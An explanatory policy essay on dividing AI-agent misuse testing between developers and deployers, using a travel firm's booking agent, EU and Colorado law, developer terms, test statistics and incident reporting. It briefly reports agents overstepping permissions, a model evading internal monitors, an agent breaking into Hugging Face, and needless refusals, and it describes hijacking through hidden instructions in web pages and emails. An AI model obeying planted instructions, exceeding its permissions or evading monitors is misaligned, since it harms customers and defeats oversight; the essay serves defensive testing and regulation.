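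Colorado's 2024 act would have gone further by exempting small deployers from having to produce a risk management programme, an impact assessment or a public statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024). To qualify, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis, a deployer would have had to employ fewer than 50 full-time staff or the equivalent, not train the system on its own data, use it only as the developer intended, and give consumers certain information from an impact assessment. In effect, a small company could have passed on the developer's assessment instead of writing its own.

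These conditions would be a poor guide to misuse, although they made some sense for discrimination, because a company's own training data can introduce bias. A travel firm with twelve employees could meet all four and still connect its agent to a payment account and a mailbox containing passport scans. A better condition would be that the agent's tools and permissions match those the developer tested.

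The exemption disappeared with the rest of the act before the act took effect. Holland & Knight (2026) report that a large AI developer had challenged the act in federal court that April, and that the US Department of Justice had intervened in support.

A developer's good results may not carry over to a customer's setting. Anthropic twice had Claude run a small vending business in its own offices, and the second attempt, with better models and oversight tools, went much better. But Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the same system lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. This is only an anecdote, and the difference may be due more to the people using the machine than to the place. A misuse test has the same problem, since a developer's staff may push an agent less hard than strangers would.

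### Moving the duty to another company

Article 25 of the AI Act can transfer a provider's duties to a company further down the supply chain. Under the current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system.

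Suppose a developer hosts a general office agent, and the travel firm configures it to rank job applicants. The firm becomes the provider under Article 25 because it has changed the agent's purpose, so it must carry out the tests in Articles 9 and 15. But the developer still controls the model, the filters and the computers the agent runs on. Article 25 assigns the provider's duties according to whose name is on the system, who modified it and who changed its purpose, so it only partly follows control. A rule based on control would have to assign those duties according to who can change each setting.

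Under the 2026 amendments, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, and must disclose known limitations and failure modes. Where relevant, it must also give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". This would help the travel firm, which could ask for a test account with detailed logs, or for the filters to be switched off during part of the test.

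However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A developer could do so in a single sentence of its terms. If the travel firm went ahead anyway, it would have all of a provider's duties but no right under this paragraph to learn how the system fails. The exception fairly protects a developer that never wanted its product used for recruitment, but it also gives every developer a reason to include the sentence, even if it knows many customers will ignore it.

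Another paragraph of Article 25 may limit the damage by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The 2026 text expressly includes suppliers of AI models. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the duties to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The requirement for a written agreement has no exception for developers that have ruled out high-risk uses. It's unclear how a court would reconcile the two paragraphs, and neither applies before December 2027.

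The travel firm's booking agent is not high-risk, so Article 25 gives the firm no right to any of this. It would have to negotiate for test access, probably with a company thousands of times its size.

### A joint duty

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) comes closest to a joint duty, although it requires no tests and concerns decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. From 1 January 2027, developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known harmful uses, training data and known limitations, and explain how to monitor it. Deployers must tell people when such a system is used to help make a decision about them, and explain the system's role if the decision goes against them.

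If somebody sues for discrimination, the court will divide the fault between developer and deployer by what each did wrong. Neither can use a contract to shift its share to the other. Suppose a court awards $1 million and finds the developer 30% at fault. The developer owes $300,000, and a clause requiring the deployer to reimburse it is void. Both companies may still buy insurance. The law firm Goodwin argues in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* that this rule may lead both sides to test their systems, even though the legislature removed the duty to assess them, because each will want evidence that it took reasonable care.

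A similar ban on shifting liability would be useful in cases of misuse. Without one, a large developer could offer to test the travel firm's agent and then require the firm to cover any loss that a careless test caused. The developer would then have little financial reason to test well.

Legislators could not simply copy the rest of Colorado's rule, though. It makes a developer liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or agreed to by contract. The ban on shifting liability also exempts unintended uses if the developer made the required disclosures. No developer intends its model to commit refund fraud, so copying this wording unchanged could excuse developers from nearly every misuse claim. Under a law on misuse, liability should depend on whether the developer intended the deployer's configuration. A developer that advertised its model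 for agents that make payments should be responsible for its own test of such an agent, whatever the criminal intended.

A joint duty also needs a rule for failures that involve both layers, because each company could test its own layer and pass while the combination still fails. The company that puts the finished agent into service should have to test the combination, unless the other company has agreed in writing to do it.

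When the developer and deployer divide the duties, supervision can be divided too. Under recitals from the European Parliament and Council, national authorities supervise deployers outside the developer's corporate group, even where the EU's AI Office supervises the developer's own agent. The two regulators would have to check whether the developer's test fits the deployer's settings. In Colorado, the attorney general will enforce both sides' duties, but the act gives the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the first budget year, on the assumption that it needs 0.4 of an extra employee.

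### What developers' terms promise

Developers test their models. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, OpenAI's position is that its models undergo internal and expert-assisted safety tests before release, and that the findings inform published system cards. A travel firm can read the cards for free. But a general statement about testing models is not a promise to test the firm's agent.

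OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, leave much of the responsibility for agents to customers. People who use "dots", OpenAI's personal agents, are responsible for the agents' actions and payments, and must set appropriate limits and provide oversight that suits the task. Anyone who builds a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT, is "solely responsible" as between themselves and OpenAI for its configuration and for the output based on it, and must ensure that the GPT complies with OpenAI's policies.

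Builders who share a GPT give OpenAI a licence to test it, but the terms don't oblige OpenAI to do so. OpenAI may also review outside applications that connect to ChatGPT, but has "no obligation" to. It offers beta services as is, with no warranty that content will be secure. A deployer that assumes OpenAI has tested its configuration may therefore be wrong.

The service terms offer customers some protection against lawsuits, but only for intellectual property claims, so this protection would not cover an airline's claim over stolen refunds. It also does not apply if the customer ignored or disabled relevant safety features, or if the claim concerns output that the customer combined with other companies' products.

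Anthropic also leaves much of the responsibility to customers. Its *K12 terms*, for schools, require Anthropic to obey the laws on providing the service and the customer to obey the laws on using it. Under a similar clause, a deployer's legal duty to test would stay with the deployer unless the two sides agreed otherwise. Anthropic's consumer terms, which ConductAtlas quotes, make the user responsible for all actions Claude takes in response to the user's inputs.

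Anthropic gives customers' security, legal and procurement teams access to audit reports such as SOC 2, and offers to email them when its main terms change. These are useful models for sharing misuse tests. An independent auditor already examines a supplier's security, and customers can read the findings without the findings becoming public. But customers also need to know when a safety filter changes, and a notice about new contract terms doesn't cover that.

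A supplier can also make its customers test. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend customers of its Azure OpenAI service against certain copyright claims if they met conditions that included testing their own products for copied material and keeping a report. A developer could make a similar offer for misuse, such as agreeing to share the losses from hijacking if the travel firm had capped refunds and passed a set of tests. The firm would then have a reason to test properly, because the developer could refuse to help if the report was poor.

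### Whether customers may run misuse tests

A developer's rules may forbid a deployer from testing its own agent. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", and customers who break these rules may lose access. An earlier version of OpenAI's business agreement similarly prohibited customers from bypassing protective measures or safety mitigations.

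The policies allow customers to use OpenAI's models for "model evaluation and benchmarking", but that permission appears in a passage about training competing models and does not lift the ban on getting around safeguards. OpenAI may also grant particular partners exceptions case by case, sometimes with written terms. A travel firm could ask for one, but the policies don't require OpenAI to grant it.

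It isn't clear how much testing the ban covers, because the policies do not define "unsolicited". OpenAI probably wouldn't object if the firm checked whether its own agent stays within a spending limit. An employee who spends a week disguising requests for refund fraud is more likely to break the ban, since the aim is to get past the model's refusals. An automated monitoring system might not be able to tell the employee from a criminal. A firm whose whole business depends on the model could reasonably decide that the risk of suspension is too high.

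Ordinary bans on misuse can also apply to testers. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy* forbids using agents to track individuals' online activities without notice or consent. The travel firm might want to test whether a dishonest customer could make its agent do this to another guest. It should use invented guests and fake profiles, which would also protect real people if the test went wrong.

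The firm can test some of its controls without the model. An employee can send a refund order straight to the payment tool, as a completely hijacked agent might, and see whether the money can go to a new card. This shows how much a criminal could steal, but not how often the criminal could get the model to send such an order. The firm has to attack the whole agent to measure that.

A law that required deployers to test should therefore also require developers to permit the tests. It could let a developer insist on advance notice, a separate account and a limit on dangerous subjects. A travel firm can test whether a fraudster could collect refunds without asking the model about nerve agents. But the developer should not be able to refuse all testing while the firm is held responsible for not testing.

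### The travel firm's own agent and a managed one

If the travel firm builds the agent itself, it can use the developer's test results for the model to decide where to focus its own tests. It then has to test the agent on a copy of its service. It might delegate this by paying the developer or a specialist, but it should still be responsible for the test, because it chose the refund limit and connected the mailbox. The developer should be responsible if its own results were misleading, for example if it tested the model with a filter that customers do not get.

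If the firm moves to a managed agent, delegating the testing becomes much easier, because the developer already has the agent's configuration and can copy it for a test. According to The Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI, Anthropic's managed service has adjustable permissions and keeps records of each session, which would help testers see where an attack succeeded.

The running costs would be small. The Machine Herald gives the price as eight cents per hour of active running time, on top of the usual charge for the model. If the firm repeated the 450 agent runs in the design used by Lee and colleagues, and each took ten minutes, the test would last 75 hours:

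75 hours × $0.08 = $6, plus the charge for the model

Most of the money would go on people to design the attacks and judge the results.

The firm should keep part of the duty even when the developer runs the agent, because a developer that tested alone would have to guess at much of what the firm knows, such as what an ordinary refund looks like and which frauds the firm has seen before.

A joint duty fits the managed agent better. The travel firm would describe its likely attackers, disclose its real limits and supply dummy accounts. The developer would run the attacks and report the results. Each would sign off on its own part. The firm should answer for any gap in the test that resulted from claiming a refund limit of $200 when the real one was $2,000, and the developer should answer for giving up after five simple attacks.

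The main new danger is that the developer can change a managed agent without the travel firm doing anything. A new filter, a different way of shortening the agent's memory or a new model version could alter the results. Even a change meant to improve safety can help attackers. Anthropic's hacking filter on Fable 5.1, for example, sent some requests to an older model that was easier to hijack. The firm needs to hear about such changes before they take effect, or at least as soon as they do.

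### What a usable report contains

A deployer can rely on a developer's report only if it can compare the agent in the report with its own. The figures in this table are invented:

| Item | What the developer should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | the model, scaffold and filters, with dates | model 5.2, scaffold 3.1, input filter of 3 November |
| Tools | everything the agent could use | browser, mailbox and payment tool |
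| Permissions | what each tool could do without approval | refunds up to $200, to the original card only |
| Elicitation effort | the attackers' skill, information, time and number of attempts | two specialists with full knowledge of the prompt, 60 hours, 400 attempts |
| Results | successes for each kind of harm, and needless refusals | 12 hijackings in 400 attempts; 9 refusals of 300 honest requests |
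| Known gaps | what the testers left out or could not do | no attacks through attached files |
| Expiry | the date or change that ends the report's validity | six months, or the next material change |
| Notice | how and when the developer will report changes | a direct message at least 14 days before a planned change |

The number of attempts is especially important if the testers found nothing. Suppose a developer reports no successful hijackings in 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the highest success rate compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about 3%. An attacker who made 50 attempts of the same kind at that rate would probably succeed at least once:

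1 − (1 − 0.03)^50 ≈ 78%

An agent could therefore be quite vulnerable even if its testers report "no successful attacks". After 10,000 attempts without a success, the upper limit on the success rate per attempt would be about 0.03%, and the same attacker's chance of succeeding would be about 1.5%. Even this result would cover only attacks like those the testers tried.

The deployer should add a short list of how its agent differs from the tested one. If the developer tested refunds to the original card but the travel firm also allows vouchers, the firm needs a new test for vouchers, though it may not need to repeat the browser tests. This list is more useful than a signed statement that the two agents are "similar", because a regulator can check each entry against the firm's settings.

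Colorado's 2026 act already requires some of this for the decisions it covers. Developers must keep version identifiers and change records for at least three years, and must notify deployers of material updates within a reasonable time. An update can be material if it alters the software, the model's parameters or the default settings. Public release notes are enough if the developer also tells each deployer directly that it has published them. This is a practical way to reach thousands of customers, but the notice should also list the misuse test results that no longer apply. Otherwise a small deployer would have to infer them from a technical list of changes.

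### Whether deployers can trust the report

Developers have a reason to make their own tests easy, since a poor result could lose them customers. With a managed agent, the developer sells both the product and the evidence that it is safe. Independent testers would help only if the developer can't replace a strict tester with a lenient one. New York's hiring audits show that formal independence achieves little when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. A regulator or an industry fund could instead assign testers and recheck their work, as in the Gujarat trial.

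Independent testers also need the developer's permission. Under its current policies, OpenAI decides which otherwise prohibited tests to approve, so its harshest critics may have the least access. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for independent AI research, under which developers would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. A law could extend this protection to deployers and the specialists they hire. The protection would need conditions, since a criminal could also claim to be a researcher, as the hackers who used Claude Code did.

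Some firms specialize in testing finished products. In a 2025 pilot, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation paired such firms with companies that used generative AI. Finding enough testers for thousands of agents would be harder, particularly testers who understand both prompt injection and airline refunds.

Secrecy is a more reasonable objection, because a developer cannot safely send every customer a list of attacks that work. Article 25 of the AI Act also protects trade secrets when an original provider has to help a new one. Colorado has a modest but useful solution, which is that a developer must tell a deployer when it withholds information the deployer needs for its own disclosures. The travel firm would at least know about the gap and could test that part itself or choose another supplier.

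The developer can often share results without sharing methods. For example, it could run its secret attacks on a copy of the deployer's agent and report that 12 of 400 succeeded, all through the mailbox. The deployer doesn't need the wording of the attacks to restrict what the agent does with emails. Someone outside the developer should still see the full record, because the deployer can't tell from the success count whether the attacks were any good.

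Deployers may also sign reports without reading them. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that requiring providers to disclose information can solve the problem of divided responsibility, and they expect agents to widen the gap between what providers and deployers know. Sending a small firm another long report could widen it further. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, recommends that people who carry out assessments under Article 27 have relevant expertise or get help. This would suit misuse reports too, but an outside expert might also sign without looking closely.

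Requiring the deployer to do a little work would probably be more effective. To write the list of differences, somebody has to open the developer's report and the deployer's settings. The deployer could also repeat three or four of the simplest tests on its finished agent, such as requesting a refund to the wrong card. An inspector could ask the person who signed to explain which tools the developer had left out. These steps wouldn't guarantee careful reading, but they would make an unread report easier to detect.

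Shared test suites could make testing cheaper and leave less room to choose tests that favour the agent. A public body or industry group would maintain common attacks for booking agents, coding agents and other types, and each deployer would adapt them to its own tools. If a suite cost $1 million a year and 1,000 firms split the cost equally, each would pay $1,000. With another $5,000 of staff time to adapt and run it, the total would be $6,000 per firm. In the earlier worked example, testing a low-harm agent was worth up to $10,000, so a shared suite could make testing worthwhile for firms that should not have to pay for a full test. This assumes that the cheaper test is as likely as a full one to lead to a fix.

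A public suite will lose value, because developers can train their models to resist its particular attacks and criminals can study what it leaves out. The organisers would need to keep some attacks private and replace them regularly. Dziemian and colleagues already keep most of their successful attacks private. Even a good suite would not test for a weakness specific to one firm, such as Cline's shared cache, so the deployer would still need to look for ways its own agent differs from others.

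## What should follow from the results

Cline had an accurate report of its agent's weakness for more than five weeks before it acted. A duty to test therefore needs rules about what a company must do with a bad result, whom it must tell and when it must test again. The most detailed templates for such rules are the EU's code of practice and AI developers' own safety policies. Both mainly cover very large harms, and the code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have to follow its part on those harms. The travel firm isn't one of them, but it can use the same method.

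### Setting a threshold before the test

Under the code, developers define tiers of risk in advance, because a company that waits for the result before deciding what is too dangerous will be tempted to decide that its own agent is fine. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do. At least one must be higher than any the model has reached, so the developer has to plan for a more dangerous model before it has one to sell.

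Many developers already had something similar. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, and nine gave conditions for halting a planned release. Most of the thresholds are descriptions rather than numbers. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, and two honest evaluators could disagree about that.

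The travel firm can be more exact about refund fraud, because the harm is money:

expected loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

A firm might decide before testing to launch only if the expected loss to other people is below $10,000 a year. A threshold for loss is more useful than one for the success rate of misuse alone, because the firm can also reduce losses by limiting the number of attempts and the amount at stake. Passport theft needs a separate threshold because a refund can't undo identity theft.

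The firm should also record its threshold with an outside party, such as a regulator or auditor, so that it can't change the threshold quietly. Voluntary policies can change quickly: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. That may be right for a voluntary policy, but a legal duty would do little to constrain a firm that could raise its threshold after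 a bad test.

### Comparing the result with the attacker's alternatives

The uplift from an agent depends on what the attacker could do without it, and developers choose different baselines for this. OpenAI's biology threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021. One of Google DeepMind's weapons thresholds compares it with a world without generative AI. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests in its policy a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

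Fixing the date prevents deployers from using each other's agents to excuse their own. Suppose ten firms sell booking agents that are equally useful to fraudsters. Each firm could truthfully claim that its agent adds nothing, because the other nine are available. But without any of the ten, a fraudster could make only twelve bookings an hour instead of 300.

However, one of the ten firms could reasonably argue that if it alone withdraws its agent, the fraudsters will probably move to a competitor and honest customers will lose a service for nothing. Anthropic's policy allows this kind of reasoning, but with conditions. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The company must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. A regulator needs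 this argument less because it can apply the same rule to all ten firms, so it should compare fraud committed with each agent to fraud committed without any booking agent.

### Leaving a margin and deciding

The code requires a safety margin between the estimated risk and the acceptable level. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the test, capabilities the testers did not draw out, and safeguards that attackers get around. If the risk is acceptable even with this margin, the developer may proceed. If not, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then assess the risk again.

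OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how this can work. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model can reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

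OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Before it had proof, OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work that fell short of the new requirements. By 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests had convinced the company that Astra did meet the threshold. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. Two days later it launched the model, first to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that only a small group of trusted testers would get the strongest cybersecurity capabilities.

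The launch had limits, and the early action is a good example of a margin for error. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran much of the testing and decided for itself when the risk was low enough. The company also monitors the model's reasoning and actions, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers instruct it to.

A deployer has the same three choices and can make them separately for each function. The travel firm could launch its agent for searching and booking, let it issue small refunds, and leave large refunds to employees.

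### Measures for deployers and developers

Who should act depends on who controls the relevant part of the agent.

| Measure | Who can take it | What it helps to prevent | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove tools or narrow permissions | deployer | any misuse that needs them | the agent does fewer tasks |
| Verify customers | deployer | repeated fraud under false names | time and some privacy |
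| Cap volume | deployer | fraud on a large scale | heavy users must ask for more |
| Require approval | deployer | hijacking, if the customer approves; fraud by customers, if an employee does | interruptions and delays |
| Monitor | both | repeated or unusual attempts | false alarms |
| Withdraw the agent | deployer | all misuse of that agent | the whole service |
| Retrain the model | developer | weaknesses shared by many products | sometimes more needless refusals |
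| Filter requests and outputs | both | patterns that the filter recognises | blocked or interrupted tasks |
| Restrict dangerous abilities | developer | rare but severe misuse | legitimate specialists need permission |
| Cut off a deployer | developer | misuse by criminal or negligent deployers | all the deployer's customers lose the service |

The developer can carry out more of the deployer's measures for a managed agent, but the deployer still has to decide which customers to trust and how much money is at stake. Once a deployer has downloaded a model, the developer can no longer filter requests or cut off anyone's access.

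Faults are usually best fixed where they arise. If the travel firm's payment tool sends refunds to any card, the firm should change the tool, not rely on the model to refuse. If the model often obeys hidden text in web pages, the developer should retrain it, because thousands of other agents have the same weakness. Until then, the firm should limit what a hijacked agent can do.

### How well the measures work and what they cost

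OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains one of the clearest tests of an approval rule, because it compares the same models with and without the rule. The models worked in realistic office software on tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The rule specified when they should stop and ask the user, such as before some purchases and messages. The card and *Path to Astra* also compare new models with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

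| Change | What the testers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rule for GPT-5.6 Sol | unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| Approval rule for Astra | unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Approval rule for Astra | data leaks | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Astra instead of GPT-5.6 Sol | failures to refuse in tests of disguised hacking requests | 41% | 8.5% |
| Astra instead of GPT-5.6 Sol | successful hijackings per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
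| Astra instead of GPT-5.6 Sol | at least one successful hijacking in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol instead of GPT-5.6 Sol | unsafe answers to the most severe biology requests | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol instead of GPT-5.6 Sol | needless refusals of harmless biology requests | 1.1% | 3.6% |

The approval rule helped the weaker model much more than the stronger one, and had no measurable effect on Astra's data leaks. A deployer that copies the rule from another product could therefore benefit much less than it expects. The office tests measured harm the user did not want, so they provide little evidence about fraud by customers.

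The comparisons between models give less precise evidence about particular measures, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways. Still, moving to a newer model may sometimes be a deployer's most effective defense against hijacking. The remaining risk is harder to estimate. As TechRepublic rightly warned, OpenAI's earlier figures measure successful attempts in a test, not the probability of a real breach.

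The biology results show the burden on legitimate users most clearly. GPT-6 Sol gave far fewer unsafe answers than its predecessor but refused about three times as many harmless requests. Astra was equally safe on the severe requests and refused only 2.2% of the harmless ones, so this trade-off is not inevitable.

Safeguards can also interrupt legitimate tasks. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks might slow, pause or stop them, including some with no direct connection to cybersecurity. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if it intervenes in a task run through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. A customer of the travel firm could end up with a flight and no hotel because of a false alarm in a system the firm does not control. The firm would need to design its agent to recover from such interruptions, and should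 test whether it does.

Even an accurate monitor produces many false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose the firm's agent handles 200,000 honest bookings and 150 fraudulent ones in a year. A monitor that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of honest bookings would raise these alerts:

- **Fraudulent bookings:** 150 × 0.9 = 135
- **Honest bookings:** 200,000 × 0.01 = 2,000

Only about 6% of the alerts would be genuine, so the firm should run a quick check after each alert and cancel the booking only if it finds something wrong.

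Developers can reduce the burden on specialists by placing fewer restrictions on them. Anthropic's policy exempts some trusted users from its filters, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved defenders fewer refusals on security work. The travel firm could similarly set higher limits for travel agencies it has known for years, but thieves would then have more reason to steal those agencies' accounts.

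### Passing findings on

A deployer that finds a weakness in the model should tell the developer, because the deployer can usually only work around it. The code makes this easier by having developers inform customers and others about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. The developer should then warn other deployers whose agents might have the same weakness. A hidden instruction in a hotel listing that works on the travel firm's agent may well work on other booking agents that use the same model. The code encourages cooperation with companies that build on a model, but under its rules on serious incidents, developers report to authorities and are not expressly required to warn other customers. A law on deployers should require these warnings.

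Developers that follow the code must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| death | 10 days |
| serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

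The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the developer has done so far. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These rules cover incidents that have caused serious harm, so a successful test attack on a copy of the travel firm's agent would not count, though it might be more useful to other firms. A deployer could send such findings to a shared database without the customer data or the exact wording of the attack.

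In the survey behind *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 70% and 91% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure whether reporting had prevented any harm.

Fear of lawsuits discourages sharing as well as testing. The code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and EU law protects the confidentiality of what developers send to the AI Office. These protections may reassure developers, but a voluntary code would not stop an airline from using the reported facts in court. A law could protect prompt reports of test findings while leaving companies liable if they failed to fix what they found.

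People who report problems need protection as well. Developers that follow the code promise not to take legal or technical action against independent evaluators who respect certain conditions, such as not misusing confidential data. A developer normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. A deployer testing its own product might not count as an independent evaluator, which is another reason to protect deployers' tests by law.

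The code lists the absence of retaliation against employees as one sign of a healthy company. Its drafters thought existing legal protection was too limited and wanted the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel that accepts anonymous reports. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report breaches anonymously and have more than one person to report to, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. In a travel firm with twelve employees, anonymity is hardly possible and the only manager may be the person who ignored the problem, so staff would need a channel outside the company.

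### Tracing an agent to its owner

An airline that notices an agent committing fraud may not know whom to tell. The same problem arose in 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that Hugging Face detected the attack but had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the traffic. The source became clear only when the two companies' separate investigations connected.

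Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent through the logs of the company that hosts its model:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive marker where the agent will read it. The marker could be an unusual reference code in a support message.
2. It notes when the agent reads the marker.
3. It asks the company hosting the model to search its logs for the marker within a short period.
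4. The company identifies the account and can warn, restrict or suspend its owner.

An owner who wants to avoid detection might remove strange codes before they reach the model, so the researchers also use markers made from information the agent needs for its task, such as a web page's combination of subject, layout and style. Removing such a marker would also make the agent worse at its job. The researchers report that they detected simple markers almost perfectly when the owner was not trying to hide, and found that the markers made from task information withstood attempts to disguise them.

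The method doesn't work on models that criminals run on their own computers. It works only if the hosting company keeps logs, and somebody has to stop authorities from using it to search people's conversations without good reason. Chocron and colleagues assume that the hosting company accepts only authorised requests, limits their number and records them for audit.

In the travel firm's case, the trace would lead to the firm's account, not the fraudster's. The firm would have to use its own records to find which customer gave the agent the task. Any duty on deployers should therefore include keeping these records long enough to answer a request. Without the records, the developer might have to choose between ignoring the fraud and suspending the whole firm.

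### When to test again

Under the code, developers must update their assessment if something materially undermines their reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each task, new uses, serious incidents, near misses and better test methods. If developers deliberately change the model, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. They also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

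A deployer could use a similar list but repeat only the relevant tests:

| Event | What the travel firm should test |
|---|---|
| A new model version | all the attacks from the last test, plus some new ones |
| A change to the developer's filters or the agent's memory | hijacking, needless refusals and interrupted bookings |
| A new tool or a higher limit | the harms it makes possible, alone and with the existing tools |
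| An incident or near miss, including one at a similar firm | the same attack and variations on it |
| A stronger method of attack | whether it works on the firm's agent |
| Six months without any of these | a short version of the original test |

OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, show why a new scaffold should count as a change even if the model stays the same. Dots run on Astra but work for much longer, start tasks on their own and handle email continuously, so OpenAI tested them separately. In one test, a dot completed a first task, several related tasks and then a final one, while the limits on what it was allowed to do kept changing. It moderately overstepped its permissions in 8.6% of cases with five tasks in between, and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI saw no severe breaches. An ordinary test with short tasks would probably not have detected this increase.

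The firm can't retest properly if the developer replaces the old model overnight. Developers should keep both versions available for a few weeks, unless the old one has a weakness too dangerous to leave in use.

### The travel firm's decision

Suppose the firm has already set its payment tool to send refunds only to the original card. A fraudster could still use a stolen card to book a trip, cancel it and ask for a travel voucher, which is easy to sell. The firm's testers try this 200 times on a copy of the agent, and it never gives them a voucher.

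As with the developer's report of no hijackings in 100 attempts, the true success rate could still be above zero. The upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the rate p at which n independent attempts would all fail 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 200 trials, it puts the upper limit on the success rate at 3 ÷ 200 = 1.5%. If real fraudsters made 10,000 attempts that resembled the trials, as many as 150 could succeed, though the true number might be zero. If one of the 200 trials had succeeded, the limit would have risen to nearly 2.4%.

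The calculation also depends on what counts as an independent attempt. In one test of dots, OpenAI sent 16,600 attack emails and recorded no successes. If every email were independent, the limit would be about 0.02% per email. But the emails arrived in 100 separate runs, and an agent that has noticed one attack may be more suspicious of the next. If we count only the runs, the limit is 3%, so up to 3 in 100 such runs could include a successful attack. Human testers then found some weaknesses in dots, although exploiting them usually took a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

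The travel firm has decided to accept an expected loss of at most $10,000 a year. Assuming the worst rate compatible with its test, it can compare several limits. All the figures are invented:

| Limits | Attempts per year | Successes at 1.5% | Largest voucher | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 150 | $400 | $60,000 |
| Smaller vouchers | 10,000 | 150 | $200 | $30,000 |
| Smaller vouchers, identity checks and a cap on claims per customer | 2,000 | 30 | $200 | $6,000 |

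Nearly all of this would be additional fraud, because a fraudster working by hand could make only 400 attempts in the time the agent takes to process 10,000 at 300 an hour.

The third set of limits meets the threshold, but only narrowly. If real fraudsters succeeded three times as often as the test suggests, the expected loss would be $18,000. The firm therefore adds another limit. Once new customers have received a combined $5,000 in vouchers, its payment software stops issuing more to new customers until an employee has checked them. No more than $5,000 can go out between checks, however easily fraudsters can fool the model. Some honest customers will have to wait for their vouchers, and the limit will fail if the employee approves everything without looking.

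With these limits, the firm can launch the agent for bookings and vouchers, but it should decide differently about passports. Suppose its testers also made 200 attempts to extract a passport scan with hidden instructions in hotel listings, and none worked. The upper limit on the success rate is again 1.5%, but a cap on spending wouldn't help people whose passports leaked. To show that fewer than one such attack in 10,000 succeeds, the firm would need about 30,000 independent attempts with no successes. It would be cheaper to keep the scans out of the agent's mailbox and have a separate program send hotels only the details they need.
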